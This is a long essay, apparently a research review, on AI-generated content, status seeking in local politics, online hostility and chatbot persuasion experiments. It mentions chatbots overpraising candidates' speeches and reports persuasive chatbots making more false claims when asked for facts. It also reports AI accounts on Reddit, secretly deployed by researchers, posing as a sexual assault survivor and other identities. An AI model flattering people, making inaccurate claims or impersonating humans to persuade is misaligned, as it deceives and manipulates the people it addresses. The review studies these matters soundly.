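The model assumes that rivals know one another's costs, judge their own chances correctly and care only about their expected gain. It also fixes the size of the prize. People's total waking time is fixed, but the part they give to politics isn't. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, extend Tullock's model to allow for this. In their version, more human-made content on a topic attracts more attention to it, but at a slowing rate, so four times the content might attract only twice the attention. They also add an AI competitor that learns from what people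 produce, and show that human and AI content can settle into a stable balance. In politics, a lively stream of videos might draw residents who used to ignore the council away from other activities, such as football, and one councillor's gain would then not be entirely the other's loss.

Politicians may also be overconfident. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) examines rivals who overestimate how much their own effort affects the result. Greater overconfidence always brings in more entrants, and it can keep more realistic people out. It makes players try harder when it is small relative to the number of players, but less hard when it is large. Chatbots that overpraise would-be candidates' speeches could plausibly draw more of them into the contest.

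People also overspend in laboratory versions of these contests. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites many experiments in which participants spent more than the model predicts, sometimes more than the prize was worth. One possible explanation is that they value winning itself as well as the prize, as one would expect of people who care about status.

The most doubtful assumption is that attention follows volume. A resident who has already decided the notorious councillor is a fool won't change her mind because he has made 250 videos. Corchón discusses two variants that allow for this. In one, extra output counts for less and less, so a rival has to make four times as many videos to double their effect. Two equal rivals then spend 12.5 each instead of 25. In the other, output has no effect, and the rivals spend nothing.

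In the other variant, one rival has a head start. Suppose residents favour the ward councillor by four to one before anyone has made a video, and both rivals have the same costs. Each then spends 16, and the councillor still wins four times in five, whether a video costs 1 or 0.1.

### Attention as the bottleneck

Those two variants come close to what sceptics think happens. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, mainly ask whether AI-made falsehoods swing elections. They argue that such falsehoods can have no effect unless people see them, and that voters in a campaign already receive more messages than they can take in. Entertainment also competes with politics for voters' time. In their view, extra supply matters only where there was a shortage or an unmet demand, and misleading political posts have never been scarce online, since anyone could already put a false caption on an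 old photograph.

They allow that AI content could matter more on subjects where few messages circulate. That exception may be big, because many council races get almost no coverage. In such a race, a few dozen competent videos could easily make up most of what a resident sees about the race.

Weedon, François and Ponak (2026) are more pessimistic in *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem*, which reports on a workshop of twenty specialists. They describe content that costs almost nothing to produce and arrives in such volume that it overwhelms both human attention and the institutions that filter information. Simon and Altay had already answered this kind of argument. They say most people rely on a few sources they trust, so rubbish from strangers mostly doesn't reach them. They add that those trusted sources would lose their audience if a competitor caught them using AI to mislead.

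The reply applies well to someone who gets her news from two newspapers and a broadcaster, but less well to a council clerk who has to open every letter, including those written by software.

Simon and Altay's other main argument is that mass persuasion rarely works. They cite an analysis of forty field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another study, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months and found very little effect. These findings are strong evidence against the fear that cheap content will change many votes.

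Evidence that political messages have weak persuasive effects is weaker evidence about their effects on status. A notorious councillor can appear on screens across the city without persuading anyone, even when much of his audience dislikes him. Rivals also keep spending despite weak effects. Simon and Altay put the cost of the 2024 American election cycle at more than $15 billion. They also cite research in which some people share falsehoods because they feel that society denies them the respect they deserve and hope to gain status by sharing them. These people want attention even from an audience that doesn't believe them.

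The 2024 elections, which Simon and Altay cite as evidence that the predicted disaster never came, are also becoming a poor guide to AI's effects. Deck (2026) reports that political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and that 90 per cent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. AI may have done little in 2024 partly because campaigns hardly used it. Simon and Altay's stronger argument, that attention is limited, doesn't depend on that year.

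Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*. They expect most people to keep consuming relatively little political news, and think AI is more likely to reinforce existing patterns of exposure and behaviour than to transform them. That resembles the contest with a head start, in which cheaper videos don't change the odds. But they also expect some of the largest effects among people and groups with few resources, because AI removes limits on what they can produce. This resembles the case in Tullock's model where a challenger catches up with the incumbent and the contest becomes harder fought. So even if AI changes few minds, it may produce more serious rivals. These are forecasts, and existing counts of AI content test them only in part.

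Politics probably gets a small share of people's attention. Meta has reported that political content makes up about 6 per cent of what Americans see on Facebook. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares that figure with the political share of chatbot conversations, which was 3.3 and 3.9 per cent in two collections and 18.7 per cent in a third. None of the three represents AI users in general, and the estimate depends heavily on which one researchers use.

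People also come across politics without seeking it. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) found that only 13.6 per cent of posts on non-political pages were political, but these pages were so numerous that they accounted for 30.8 per cent of all political posts. Someone who follows no politicians may still see a post about the notorious councillor on a gardening page.

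### How much political content is AI-made

Before the 2024 presidential election, AI-generated content was more common among images than among texts on the social network X. In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran detection software on 24.7 million election posts from July to September 2024. The software classed about 12 per cent of the images and 1.4 per cent of the texts as AI-generated.

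Almost a quarter of the users who posted any image posted at least one made by AI, but a small minority of accounts shared most of the AI content. Three per cent of the accounts that shared any AI text accounted for 80 per cent of it, and ten per cent of those that shared AI images accounted for 80 per cent of those images. The heaviest and most successful spreaders were also more likely to behave like automated accounts.

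Among candidates, AI text was about as common as AI images. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) started from a list of 12,977 candidates for American offices between 2023 and 2025 and collected the candidate websites, emails and X posts they could find. Detection software flagged 7.6 per cent of the text samples and 6.1 per cent of the images. Chen and colleagues found a lower share of AI text and a higher share of AI images among X users in general, but the two studies used different detectors and covered different periods. AI use rose between 2024 and 2025 in US House and state legislative races.

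The figure for images needs particular caution. When the researchers tested their image detector on 340 pictures that Chen and colleagues had classified, its results differed from theirs about 22 per cent of the time. It missed many AI pictures and flagged about one in ten of the ordinary ones. At that rate, it could have flagged 6.1 per cent of the campaign images even if AI had made none of them. The comparisons between candidates are more useful than the totals, provided that the detector makes similar mistakes for each candidate.

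Challengers used more AI than incumbents. With party, office, funding and state law held constant, incumbents scored about 20 per cent lower on the researchers' measure of AI use. One would expect this if AI helped weaker campaigns catch up, but the gap was only 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. Money made even less difference. A campaign with about $238,000 scored 0.002 higher than one with about $20,000. Access to the tools therefore seems fairly even, at least among people who had already reached a general election. Gueorguieva and colleagues kept only the top two finishers in each race, so their data can't show whether anyone stood because of AI who otherwise wouldn't have.

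These counts also don't show how much attention AI content gets, because a post that nobody reads counts as much as one that a million people see. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) comes closer by looking at reactions to misleading pictures and videos on X to which users had attached corrections. AI-made items spread unusually widely, mainly through likes, while real pictures with false captions drew more replies. People apparently liked the AI pictures without engaging further. The sample includes only posts that users corrected, so all of them were probably more popular than average.

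AI can raise output. *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of a Russian-backed website that published considerably more after adopting AI, while its articles remained as credible and persuasive as before. The study covers only one well-supported operation, and ordinary users may respond differently.

The best evidence on ordinary users comes from LinkedIn. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored 995,629 posts for AI writing on a scale from 0 to 1. Among posts by the same author, each 0.1 rise in the score was associated with 1.5 per cent more reactions and comments. Most of the difference came from higher-scoring posts being longer and containing fewer links. The gain is small, but it gives each author a reason to use AI even if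 readers as a group would prefer that nobody did.

Authors who increased their use of AI posted 10.7 per cent more often than before. That is far less than the tenfold rise in the councillors' example, though nobody knows how much time or money AI saved these authors. People who reduced their use of AI also posted more often, by 4.5 per cent, so AI probably wasn't the only reason for the increase. LinkedIn may be a poor guide to politics, since the heaviest users of AI wrote about politics in only 1.6 per cent of their posts, against 5.9 per cent for the lightest users.

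## What social media shows about status seeking in politics

Social media made political publishing almost free years before chatbots could write posts, and it attached a public score to nearly everything people published. It is therefore the closest precedent for how AI might affect the contest for status. Researchers disagree about whether the platforms changed how people behave or mostly gave a bigger audience to people who already behaved that way.

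### Recognition, reputation and reaction

William Davies argues in a 2021 New Left Review essay that social media has deeply changed recognition. He starts from Taylor's and Honneth's view that people need recognition from others, and asks what platforms give them instead.

Suppose a resident posts a long account of how the council mishandled her mother's care. She wants people to understand what happened and take her seriously. She gets forty likes, three angry faces and a share with a joke added. People can like her post without finishing it. Davies calls this kind of response "reaction" and thinks platforms treat it as a kind of reflex that needs no deliberation.

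Reactions to the resident's posts accumulate, and her followers and old posts stay attached to her profile, where strangers can use them to decide whether she is worth their time. Davies calls this accumulated stock "reputation" and compares it to capital, with reactions as the currency other people use to invest in it. He contrasts this with an older ideal of public debate, in which a critic judged a book on its merits, whoever had written it. On a platform, a reply to her argument is also a small investment in her reputation or an attack on it, and everyone involved knows that others can look it up later.

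Reputation is also very unequal, because people with large followings are easier to find and so gain followers faster. If the notorious councillor has 90,000 followers and ninety-nine other people who post about the council have 100 each, the average is 999, and everyone except him is far below it. Davies thinks this breeds resentment, since merit never seems to decide who gets esteem and somebody else always had a head start. People at the top aren't secure either, because a reputation can collapse quickly. Davies gives the example of Donald Trump, who had 73 million Twitter followers as president and still fixated on how unfairly people treated him.

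Davies concludes that platforms spread a feeling of misrecognition to nearly everyone, including people who are well off and culturally included but don't feel that way. Majorities then borrow the language of minority rights, in what he calls an arms race. The companies have little reason to stop it, because people who are still struggling for recognition keep revealing information about themselves, which the companies collect.

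The distinction between recognition, reputation and reaction is useful, and a very unequal ranking could plausibly leave most people feeling that they get too little recognition. But Davies doesn't measure how recognised people feel, whether or not they use a platform. Trump is also an awkward example, because he sought publicity decades before Twitter existed. He could equally illustrate the opposite theory, that platforms attract and display people who already cared a great deal about status.

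### The same people, with a bigger audience

People find political discussion nastier online. On a scale from 0 to 1, Americans rated the hostility of online discussions at 0.57 and of face-to-face ones at 0.38, while Danes rated them at 0.65 and 0.34. Bor and Petersen (2021), in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, tried to explain this gap with eight studies of 8,434 people. They chose the two countries for their differences, since the United States is polarised and distrustful and Denmark is neither.

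A popular explanation for online hostility is that otherwise decent people write things on the internet that they would never say face to face, because they can't see each other and many are anonymous. If so, many people should be hostile online but polite in person.

Bor and Petersen asked people how often they had made offensive or threatening political comments online and offline, and found very few who were hostile only online. Average hostility was about the same in both settings, and a person's offline hostility accounted for between 64 and 79 per cent of the variation in online hostility. About two-thirds of the people in the two best samples said they were never hostile, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a list that included milder offences, such as making fun of opponents. Most people then admitted to at least one, and the correlation between online and offline hostility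 was 0.84.

Hostile people also tended to score higher on "status-driven risk taking", the willingness to run great risks for wealth or social standing. Bor and Petersen measured this partly by asking respondents whether they would enjoy being famous and powerful even at a high risk of assassination. In their first American survey, the highest possible scorers were predicted to be 0.29 points more hostile than the lowest, both online and offline, compared with an average hostility of 0.07. High scorers also talked about politics more in both settings.

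The hostility of status-driven people seems to be deliberate. In one experiment, 1,640 Americans read a Facebook post about immigration and were asked to write a reply that matched its tone. Status-driven people did this as well as anyone else, so they can evidently tell how rude a message is and write a civil one when asked.

Bor and Petersen think online discussion seems worse mainly because people can see so much more of it. A rude comment online can reach many more people than a rude remark at a dinner party. On a scale from 0 to 1, Danes scored 0.17 for how often they saw someone insult a stranger in face-to-face political discussions and 0.38 for how often they saw it online. For insults aimed at themselves, they scored 0.11 face to face and 0.15 online. Americans showed the same pattern, with smaller differences.

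This is good evidence against the idea that the internet turns peaceful people into bullies. It is weaker evidence that a desire for status explains the bullying. Status-driven risk taking, together with age, sex, education, income and similar characteristics, accounted for only 18 to 31 per cent of the variation in hostility, so most of the variation has some other source. The questionnaire is also an odd measure of the desire for respect. Several items are about money, such as risking one's life for buried treasure, and a fear of explosives would lower the score of someone who craves admiration. The questionnaire probably measures the desire for dominance much better than the desire for prestige.

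The comparison between online and offline hostility also cannot show where the hostility came from. If ten years on Twitter have made someone more hostile both online and in person, he will report equal hostility in both places. To rule this out, researchers would need to know how hostile he was before he joined.

Bor, Petersen and two colleagues have since surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries for *Social media users experience more political hostility*. The link between online and offline hostility held in every country, as did the link between hostility and status seeking. Hostility was more common in less democratic or more economically unequal countries. These differences are hard to explain if platforms cause the hostility, since people in very different countries use the same few platforms.

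Dolan (2026), in *Social media users tend to face more political hostility*, adds that young men were consistently the most hostile group and that the United States was fairly typical for a country with high inequality. The researchers suspect that large inequalities make people compete harder for position. Their survey can't establish this, and hostile online debate might itself weaken democratic institutions. The survey also relies on self-reported behaviour, although a follow-up dice-game experiment suggested that people were answering honestly.

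People in less democratic countries met more hostility on social media but were also more likely to see it as a means of liberation and free expression, which doesn't fit well with Davies's pessimism. People whose government has never listened to them may see having an audience as a gain, even if that audience is quarrelsome.

The team accepts that platforms do some harm. In an article for The Conversation, they describe social networks as a distorting prism, because the people who post most about politics are more radical than average and algorithms promote whatever provokes a response. More moderate users tend to avoid arguments where good faith is rarely rewarded. As a result, readers can easily overestimate how common extreme views are.

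### Learning what gets likes

Likes and shares might teach people to express more anger, including people who were already hostile. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) presents evidence for this from 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. Half of these users had tweeted about the Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court, and the others about United Airlines having a passenger forcibly removed from a plane.

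The researchers trained software to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, combined with blame or a wish to punish. They then looked at what users did the day after their outraged tweets did unusually well. They controlled for how much each person tweeted and for reactions to their other tweets, because people post more of everything when they get more likes.

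When reactions to a user's outraged tweets doubled, the model predicted 2 to 3 per cent more outrage from that user the next day. Brady and colleagues argue that this small effect can build up over time, and that politicians with large followings sometimes get far more than double their usual response. The effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer. They may have done most of their learning in their early months, but the study didn't follow anyone from their first day.

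Users also seem to copy the people around them. Those with more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage, whatever their own ideology, and likes had less influence on whether they did so. But people choose whom to follow, so users who were already prone to outrage may have chosen networks like these.

To separate copying from choosing, the researchers ran two experiments with 120 people each on a simulated version of Twitter. Participants scrolled through twelve tweets from their "new" network, then chose thirty times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. At first, people whose network was mostly outraged chose outraged tweets by about five to one, while those who had seen only neutral tweets chose neutral ones by less than two to one. In one experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average in both networks, and both groups chose them more often over time.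 In the other, neutral tweets earned more likes in the neutral network, and people there learned to post those instead.

What people learn to post depends on what their audience rewards, so an audience that rewarded calm posts could teach people to be calm. The experiments show that people can work out what an audience wants and supply it. But because the researchers gave participants an incentive to collect likes, the experiments don't show how many people care enough to do this in ordinary life.

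The learning account is compatible with most of Bor and Petersen's findings. Brady and colleagues measured outrage, while Bor and Petersen measured intimidation, and people can express outrage without intimidating anybody, as when a resident calls police stops of a religious minority disgraceful. Status-driven people may also be the quickest to notice what earns a reaction. Brady and colleagues think learning and people's choice of company probably reinforce each other.

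However, people may be learning from an exaggerated picture of other people's outrage. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt while writing a post, then asked other people to judge the same posts. Readers consistently saw more outrage than the writers had reported. A newcomer who imitates such posts could therefore end up angrier than the people who wrote them. In another of their experiments, Bor and Petersen found that people considered a hostile message no more offensive on an internet forum than at a town hall meeting. Both findings can be true, since people may overestimate each other's anger in person as well as online.

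### Moral talk as a bid for status

Research on learning explains how people discover what an audience rewards, but it explains little about why they want the reward. The philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke use "moral grandstanding" to mean using moral talk to gain status. A councillor might demand a colleague's resignation over a minor lapse to appear the most principled person in the room. In surveys published in 2019, the psychologist Joshua Grubbs and colleagues found that people more strongly motivated to grandstand had more status-seeking personalities and reported more moral and political conflict in their daily lives. This is a correlation, so frequent arguments may also lead people to care more about how they look in them.

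*WTF?! Covid-19, indignation, and the internet* gives a more charitable account of similar behaviour. Someone who expresses indignation shows an audience what she values, which helps her find and stay close to people who share those values. Others may still see some self-aggrandisement in it.

The grandstander wants status, while the indignant person may only want recognition as a member of a group. The same post can serve both purposes. Its author may not know which one she had in mind, and an observer who counts outraged posts can't tell. The difference affects how fierce the contest gets, because only status is scarce.

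### Changing the feed

Researchers can test some of the critics' claims about platforms by changing what people see. Early results gave those claims little support. In collaborations with Meta, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these changes affected polarisation. Another study moved X users between the chronological and algorithmic feeds and found mixed effects on political opinions, but no change in how people felt about the other side.

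Those changes were blunt, since a chronological feed can still be full of insults if the people someone follows are insulting. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted hostile posts directly in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X installed a browser extension for ten days. An LLM checked each political post for eight signs of partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, and picked out posts with at least four. These made up about a tenth of what people normally saw.

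After three days without any changes, the extension pushed these posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds stayed the same. The researchers didn't delete anything, and one of them, Chenyan Jia, told Northeastern University that this was a precaution against censorship concerns. Most participants noticed no difference.

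Afterwards, everyone rated the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who had seen fewer hostile posts rated it 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each effect with about three years of change in American partisan feeling. Anger fell or rose by about five points out of 100 during the experiment, but the change had worn off by the final survey.

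The estimates are imprecise, and the true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about four degrees. Oddly, adding roughly a quarter more hostile content changed feelings about as much as removing nine-tenths of it. Still, the two effects were in opposite directions, as we would expect if the posts were responsible.

In a larger and longer test, Stray and colleagues assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X, and followed them for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. One alternative replaced political posts with ones that an LLM predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Another added news from credible sources with a range of political views.

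On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees, and lowered a broader index of polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. In American surveys that gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the reduction equals roughly two and a half years of growth. People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. They reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on well-being or on empathy for the other side.

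The suspicion about ranking has some laboratory support. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which combining personal recommendations with rewards for engagement made an audience more polarised.

Whether hostility earns engagement is less clear. Brady and colleagues cite research in which outrage attracted more likes and shares. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that the most hostile political posts did no better than moderate ones. If that holds generally, people who want reactions have a reason to post about politics but little reason to be hostile.

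These experiments changed what people read but not the responses to their own posts. A participant might see fewer insults, but her post about her mother's care would still get forty likes and a joke. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed the ranking for everybody, partly because content creators would adapt to the new incentives. To test Davies's claim properly, researchers would need to change those incentives, for instance by hiding like and follower counts or showing newcomers' posts to more people, and then ask users whether they felt others took them seriously.

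### What cheaper posting would do

The evidence best supports Davies's claim that reactions affect what people express. Brady and colleagues measured a small effect, but it appeared in both of their groups of Twitter users and in their experiments. Davies's claim that platforms make nearly everyone feel misrecognised remains untested, because none of these studies measured how recognised people felt. Bor and Petersen give good reason to doubt one version of this claim, that resentment at being misrecognised makes ordinary users aggressive. But people can resent their lack of followers without insulting anybody, so his broader claim could still be true.

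The two accounts of online anger lead to different expectations about AI. Suppose 1,000 residents follow city politics. Fifty enjoy a fight and post four times a day, while the other 950 post once every ten days. The fifty write 200 of the 295 daily posts, or 68 per cent. If AI let everyone post twice as much, the total would double and the fifty's share would stay the same. If only the fifty used it, they would write 400 of 495 posts, or 81 per cent.

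Bor and Petersen's account makes the second outcome more likely. Moderate people mostly stay out of political arguments because they find them unpleasant, and a tool that makes writing easier doesn't change that. The tool instead helps people who already had more to say than time to say it. Software that is polite by default wouldn't restrain them much, since they can already write politely and often choose not to.

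The learning account makes it more plausible that AI would draw in new people. A resident whose clumsy posts used to get two likes might get twenty for one a chatbot had polished, and post again the next day. Newcomers should respond to likes more strongly than veterans, if the pattern on Twitter holds. Whether they become angrier would depend on what their audience rewarded.

But likes depend on readers' attention, which is limited. If everyone posts twice as often and readers give the same number of likes, the average post gets half as many. Some newcomers would then find posting less rewarding than they had hoped and give up.

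Existing data fit the first explanation somewhat better, since a small minority of accounts shared most of the AI text that Chen and colleagues found on X. Some of those accounts may have been automated, however, so this may be weak evidence about ordinary people with strong ambitions. The LinkedIn study followed people who already posted, so it can't show how many others started because of AI. Researchers could find out by giving chatbot access to a random selection of people who have never posted about politics and counting how many start and how many are still posting a few months later.

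## Persuasion tailored to a person's identity

Unlike a social media post, which has the same wording for every reader, a chatbot can adapt to each person in conversation. If people need recognition as much as Taylor and Honneth thought, a chatbot with information about their identity might persuade them by offering it. Most experiments so far, however, suggest that chatbots persuade by supplying many facts.

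### Three ways to use an identity

Suppose a city council plans to sell an old market hall, and opponents of the sale set up a chatbot to win residents over. If the chatbot has personal data showing that a resident is seventy and doesn't drive, it can point out that the nearest supermarket is two bus rides away. A good canvasser would choose the same argument, which implies nothing about how the city regards the resident.

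The chatbot might instead address her as a member of a slighted group, and tell her that the council has treated the east side of the city with contempt for thirty years and is doing so again. If she already felt ignored, she may care more about having that injury acknowledged than about any fact concerning the hall.

Or the chatbot might claim an identity of its own, such as a trader who has kept a stall there for twenty years. She may then trust it on matters she can't check, and feel rude contradicting someone with so much to lose. This tactic relies on who the chatbot claims to be and requires no information about her.

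Only the appeal to a slight depends directly on the wish for recognition. Researchers have mostly studied personal data.

### What personal data add

Early results conflicted. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found across four studies with 1,788 people that messages ChatGPT matched to readers' psychological profiles had more influence than unmatched ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) report that tailoring political messages to readers' demographic characteristics made them no more persuasive, though they expected later models or other methods to do better.

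The best-known figure comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people hold short online debates on questions such as school uniforms, either with another person or with GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Half of the opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent's side were 81.2 per cent higher than when the opponent was a person without it. An increase of that size would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 64 per cent.

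The 81.2 per cent combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of the data. Without the data, GPT-4's odds were already 21.9 per cent higher than a human debater's, so the data account for an increase of about 49 per cent (1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49). That estimate is very uncertain, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a slight reduction in the odds to more than a doubling. The original article reported the effect of the data as statistically significant. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues fixed a calculation error and withdrew that conclusion in *Author Correction* (September 2026). A month later, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still presented 81.2 per cent as the gain from personalisation alone.

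*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found a small gain. Its three experiments covered 76,977 British adults, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. The study compared them with people who had no such conversation.

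The researchers personalised the conversations in several ways. The simplest method put the participant's starting opinion, and her own explanation of it, into the model's instructions. The most elaborate used a second model, trained to pick from a dozen or more possible replies the one most likely to persuade that participant, given facts such as her age, ideology and party. On average, personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points, and no method increased it by more than one point.

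Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence did far more than personalization, raising the average shift from 8.3 points under a basic instruction to 10.6. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so by this rough measure, giving the models information about a person had a smaller effect than two additional claims.

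Experiments before elections gave a similar result. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Among more than 2,300 Americans, a three-round conversation shifted preferences between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump by two to three points out of 100 (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The effects in Canada and Poland were about ten points. There, the researchers also tested chatbots that could not use facts and others that did not personalise their arguments. The table compares these results with the British ones.

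| Experiment | Personalisation | Facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, UK | Adding it gained 0.4 points | Asking for them gained 2.3 points |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada | Removing it made no significant difference | Removing them cut the effect by more than half |
| Lin and colleagues, Poland | Removing it made no significant difference | Removing them cut the effect by about 78 per cent |

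These comparisons may understate how personal the conversations were. A chatbot given no data about a resident can still learn from what she says, for example that she takes the bus because she can't drive. In the British experiments, a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and some of that advantage may come from answering the person's own concerns. The experiments do show that giving the model a person's age and party beforehand adds little to its persuasiveness.

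The strongest evidence that AI persuades through facts comes from a contest with experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 leading competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who were paid to prepare. AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The researchers then brought most of the debaters back and coached them with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. But when the AI had to write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

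Slowing the AI down also made people feel less understood, by 6.8 points out of 100, but their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly twice as much. Feeling understood may still have helped to persuade them. But human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts did no better than the rest, which counts against the idea that acknowledgement is the main reason people are persuaded.

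### More claims, less accuracy

Chatbots asked to produce many facts get a larger share of them wrong. In the British experiments, fact-checking software rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, accuracy fell from 78 per cent under other instructions to 62 per cent when the researchers asked for facts. They estimated that combining all the most persuasive settings would shift opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of claims inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average condition.

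The errors don't seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. David Rand, who worked on both the British study and the election study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than truth. But listeners can't tell the two apart. In the contest with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought they had been lied to.

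In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told them to stick to the facts.

### Appeals to a slight

There is much less evidence on the effect of telling people that others look down on their group. In the closest tests, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried two related techniques, moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Both persuaded people less than simply instructing the model to be as persuasive as it could.

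Changing an opinion may be the wrong test, though, because Honneth's theory is about people who already feel injured and then decide to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied action directly, with 14,779 British adults and real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and the right of asylum seekers to work. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign with their own names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

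That experiment compared eight strategies. In one, identity labelling, the AI encouraged participants to see themselves as people who turn their values into action. Another tried to arouse empathy and moral outrage at an injustice. Facts about the issue were the most effective way to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures, though they still added 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies added 23.7. The best single strategies, which got people to plan when and how they would sign or to make gradually firmer commitments, added about 21. Identity labelling and outrage fell between those strategies and facts.

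Appeals to identity work, but apparently no better than a practical nudge. For a theory of recognition, the more interesting finding is that the AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, and produced signatures mainly among those who did. An appeal to people's sense of being slighted could therefore fail to change opinions in every experiment and still bring aggrieved people into politics.

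None of these strategies involved telling participants that anyone despised them. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026) comes closer by making group membership the subject of the conversation. Its chatbot encourages white Americans to see Latin American immigrants as part of one shared group, as people who can hold two identities, or as a separate group. Even the separate-group version is about where the boundary lies, and a person can believe in a boundary without feeling insulted by the people on the other side. Ferrari and Smith tested a message about status threat, which hardly affected voters' choices, but it was not part of a conversation.

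### Who seems to be speaking

People seem to care more about an AI's intentions than about its identity. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports that participants expressed less trust in an AI from an out-group country but argued with it no more than with the other AI and moved just as far towards its position. Labelling the speaker as an AI made no real difference either. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), support for a policy rose by 13.1 points among people who saw the label and 12.6 among those who didn't, although almost everyone who saw it remembered it. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce its effect. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that a chatbot was also less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased.

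Salvi and colleagues also found that participants who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its side than those who thought they were debating a person. The researchers suggest that people may find it easier to accept losing when no human has won. Participants may also have guessed "AI" because the arguments were good. If the first explanation is right, a chatbot that poses as a person gains credibility but also brings back the rivalry that makes people reluctant to give way.

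Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post more than a thousand comments on r/changemyview, a section of the discussion site Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (2025), the accounts posed as people such as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. They also tailored arguments to users' posting histories, according to BGR's *Researchers Ran An Unauthorized AI Experiment On Redditors*.

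Each of these identities would help an argument in a different way. A survivor can describe an experience that others feel unable to question. A black critic of a black movement can say things that readers might dismiss as prejudice if a white person wrote them. In both cases, readers listen because of who they think the speaker is.

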